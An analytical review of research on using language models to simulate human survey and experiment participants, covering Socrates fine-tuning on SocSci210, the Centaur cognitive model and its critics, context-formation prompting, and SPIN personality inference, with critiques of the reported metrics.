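In the main test, Kolluri and colleagues trained models on 170 studies and tested them on the other 40. They measured group fit by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. Unlike total variation distance, it penalises near misses less than large ones. They rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.15 is 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Individual accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

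| Model | Distance from human answers | Individual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal guess | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o with five people's answers to a similar question | 0.161 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 0.181 | 74.0 |

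The fine-tuned models are called Socrates. The reported 26% improvement is the fall in distance from 0.205 to 0.151, and the 13% lead over GPT-4o is the difference between 0.174 and 0.151. Both comparisons make the training look more effective than it was. Untrained Qwen did no better than a uniform guess, and telling it to reason first achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement. The lead over GPT-4o falls to 6% when GPT-4o also sees a few human answers.

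Supervised fine-tuning made individual predictions worse, while DPO made them better, another case in which group and individual accuracy did not improve together. GPT-4o's answers cluster near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.154, which limits its error on any one person. The standard deviation was 0.192 for human answers and 0.195 for the Llama version of Socrates, so training on real answers restored the variety that simulated groups usually lack.

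Kolluri and colleagues estimate that a second sample of real people would still be 0.125 away from the first, which would put Socrates close to the best achievable result. That estimate looks too high. SocSci210 has about 480 answers for each combination of condition and question, and resampling that many answers typically shifts the distribution by less than 0.02. A shift of 0.125 would be normal for a sample of about ten. Unless many of the test groups were tiny, there is much more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

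### New conditions, participants and subgroups

A researcher who already has data on a topic could first train the model on that data. In a second test, Kolluri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three-quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest. The distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. When they held out questions instead, it fell by 49%.

A model could do well on held-out conditions without learning anything about treatments. Its training data already includes people's answers to the same question under other conditions, and if the treatments have small effects, repeating those answers is nearly right. Kolluri and colleagues don't report a baseline that does this, which would serve the same purpose as Shao and colleagues' zero reference. They also score distributions rather than treatment effects, so the 71% doesn't show that the model can predict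 which message works best.

Accuracy on new participants was tested after training on between 1% and 50% of the people in each of the 170 studies. The gains levelled off at about 10%, or roughly 190 people per study, at which point DPO had raised individual accuracy from 71% to 75%. But the model learned from all 170 studies at once, so a single pilot with 190 participants might help much less.

The 10.6% average reduction in demographic disparity also comes from the Llama model. For each attribute, such as income, Kolluri and colleagues measured disparity as the gap in distance between the best-simulated group and the worst. Distances within subgroups fell by 28.5% on average, so the remaining gap is larger relative to the remaining error. For income, the gap widened. The distance fell from 0.131 to 0.040 for people earning under $5,000, but only from 0.254 to 0.196 for those earning $150,000–175,000.

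### Centaur

SocSci210 treats each answer separately. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model called Centaur on whole sessions, with each text containing one participant's instructions, choices and feedback in order. The texts were transcribed by hand from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, mostly in learning and decision-making tasks. Training left the 70 billion parameters of the base model, Llama 3.1, unchanged and adjusted a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the words that recorded human choices counted towards the loss.

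Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from everything that person has done so far. On participants it had not seen, its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. The three therefore typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, 56% and 57% respectively (e^−0.44 and so on). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when a familiar task had a new cover story about magic carpets, and when a gambling task had three options instead of two. The specialised models were at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each individual, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everyone.

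Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that a model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor simulated participant. Suppose a person chooses option A for 53 rounds, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and chooses option B for the remaining 47. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the rule starts with A and then runs on its own answers, it never switches to B as the person did.

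They found something similar when they fed Centaur its own earlier answers in a task where the better option changed halfway through. Some runs never switched, and others wavered as if choosing at random. Llama without the fine-tuning predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. This task compared the models with a simple learning model, not with people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

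The two groups disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own answers in this task, and reported an average score of 54.1, against 52.8 for people, and a similar amount of exploration. Namazova and colleagues found no sign that the number of remaining choices affected Centaur's behaviour. Their finding is compatible with the similar average scores but harder to reconcile with the similar exploration.

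*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) partly answers this criticism. It used Centaur's simulated choices to find theories that also held for people. Its task had independent rounds and no feedback, so errors could not build up from one choice to the next. Centaur may therefore be usable for one-off decisions close to its training data, but much less so for learning over time.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. On four tasks, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. It did so on two of them when everything except the sequence of choices was deleted. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

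The "J" test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the transcript showed a participant who kept ignoring the order. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof". The Centaur team had not responded to Live Science's questions by publication.

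Other critics argue that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching outputs cannot establish a humanlike process. These objections matter for psychological theory, but a stand-in for participants need only behave like them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a complaint more relevant to simulation, that Centaur behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Critics cited by *Science* (2025) say that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. A researcher who used it to pilot a memory test would make the test too hard.

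### Context formation and navigation

Human data are scarcest for new experiments, so some researchers try to supply the missing structure through the prompt instead of through training. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) divides this structure into two parts. Context formation describes the experiment's conditions and specifies which one the agent is in. Context navigation gives the agent instructions on how to reason.

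The main test is a game about queues. A product is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability, and each period of waiting costs $1. In one condition no buyer knows the value, and in the other about half do. When some buyers know the value, an empty queue is a bad sign, because informed buyers may have stayed away, and a long one is a good sign. In the table, a negative number in the first column means that people buy less from an empty queue when some buyers are informed, and a positive number in the second means that waiting puts them off less.

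| | Empty queue | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| People, two replications | −0.84 and −1.09 | 0.22 and 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 0.59 | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o, context formation | −0.77 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o, formation and navigation | −0.42 | 1.60 |

With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o's uninformed agents compared the expected value of $1.75 with the cost of waiting, bought only at the shortest wait, and ignored what the queue revealed. With context formation, they followed the same rule and still never bought at longer waits, so the second effect could not be estimated. With both parts, both effects had the right direction, but the first was about a third of the original human effect and the second was nearly twice as large.

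In a simpler task, agents decided whether to buy groceries at various prices. They distrusted a price of zero and often refused free products until they learned through context formation that the study varied prices on purpose. In a crowdfunding game, the result was still significantly in the wrong direction with context formation alone, and adding navigation reversed the direction. With both parts, every model tested reproduced the direction of the human result in all three experiments. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only context formation.

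The navigation prompts give agents much of the answer. In the queue game, the prompt tells them to consider what "the observable cue" suggests and update their beliefs, which is the behaviour the experiment was designed to detect. In the crowdfunding game, it tells them to apply Bayes' rule, which few participants would do. If the agents then reproduce the effect, this shows that the proposed mechanism produces it, but not that people use that mechanism. Kong and colleagues accept that a new experiment has no known explanation on which to base the prompt, and suggest using pilot studies in which people think aloud.

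Context formation also has a drawback, since it reveals conditions that human participants never hear about, which could help agents guess the hypothesis or recognise a published study. Kong and colleagues argue that a model relying on memory would also have succeeded with the ordinary instructions, but the model may recall the study only when given the fuller description.

### Personality inference with SPIN

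SPIN, another method from 2026, adds structure to the person instead of the experiment. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* describes three separate calls to the same model:

1. The model reads the participant's profile, without the task, and scores five traits, such as fairness sensitivity and uncertainty aversion, from 0 to 1. It also writes rules such as "betrayal risk reduces cooperation", each with a strength.
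2. It reads these traits and the situation, but not the original profile, and scores six temporary states, such as trust and conflict.
3. It reads only the states and the situation, and decides.

The traits stay fixed across tasks, while the states change with each one. The test used two classic studies from *HumanStudy-Bench*, one on choices under uncertainty and the other on students' beliefs about campus drinking. The score for each result is 1 minus the error as a share of the possible range, averaged over results:

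| Model | Task only | Best of five other prompts | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.704 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.821 |

SPIN ranked first with all four models. Skipping the states lowered the average by 0.036–0.055, and skipping the traits lowered it by 0.021–0.033. Replacing the fixed lists with free-form notes lowered the score on the uncertainty study by 0.089–0.152, so the gain does not come merely from extra reasoning.

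However, the scoring is lenient. One task is Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes one box or two after a computer has predicted the choice. In the original study 65% of people took one box, so a model whose agents all take one box scores 0.65. Gemini scored exactly 0.65 with every prompt, including SPIN. The method may also do less well on other subjects, because the designers chose the traits and states to suit social dilemmas and judgments under uncertainty.

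### Whether fidelity makes one person more consistent

Reusing the same traits should make a SPIN agent more coherent across tasks, but the method's stated target is group results, not any individual's series of answers. Kolluri et al. and Kong et al. also score fidelity without interviewing the same agent twice.

Training like that of Socrates could even reduce retest consistency. The persona contains only demographic facts, which don't determine most of a person's answers, yet the model's answers vary as much as people's do. Much of that variation must come from random sampling, so an agent may answer differently on a second run. A real participant's answers depend on lasting opinions as well as demographics, but the persona omits those opinions. The training also doesn't link one participant's answers to each other, so an agent could oppose a policy in one answer and support it in the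 next.

Neumann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers for different groups were consistent with each other less often after training on human ratings. This is a reason for caution, although their test did not follow a single simulated person.

Centaur's training suits this purpose better because it uses whole sessions, so the model can learn how a person's earlier choices relate to later ones. In one learning task, its simulated participants split into distinct strategies much as people do. But an agent can also be far too consistent, as in the runs that never switched options. SocSci210 contains about seven answers per participant, so researchers could train a model on each participant's answers as a sequence and check whether the simulated answers correlate with one another as strongly as the real ones.
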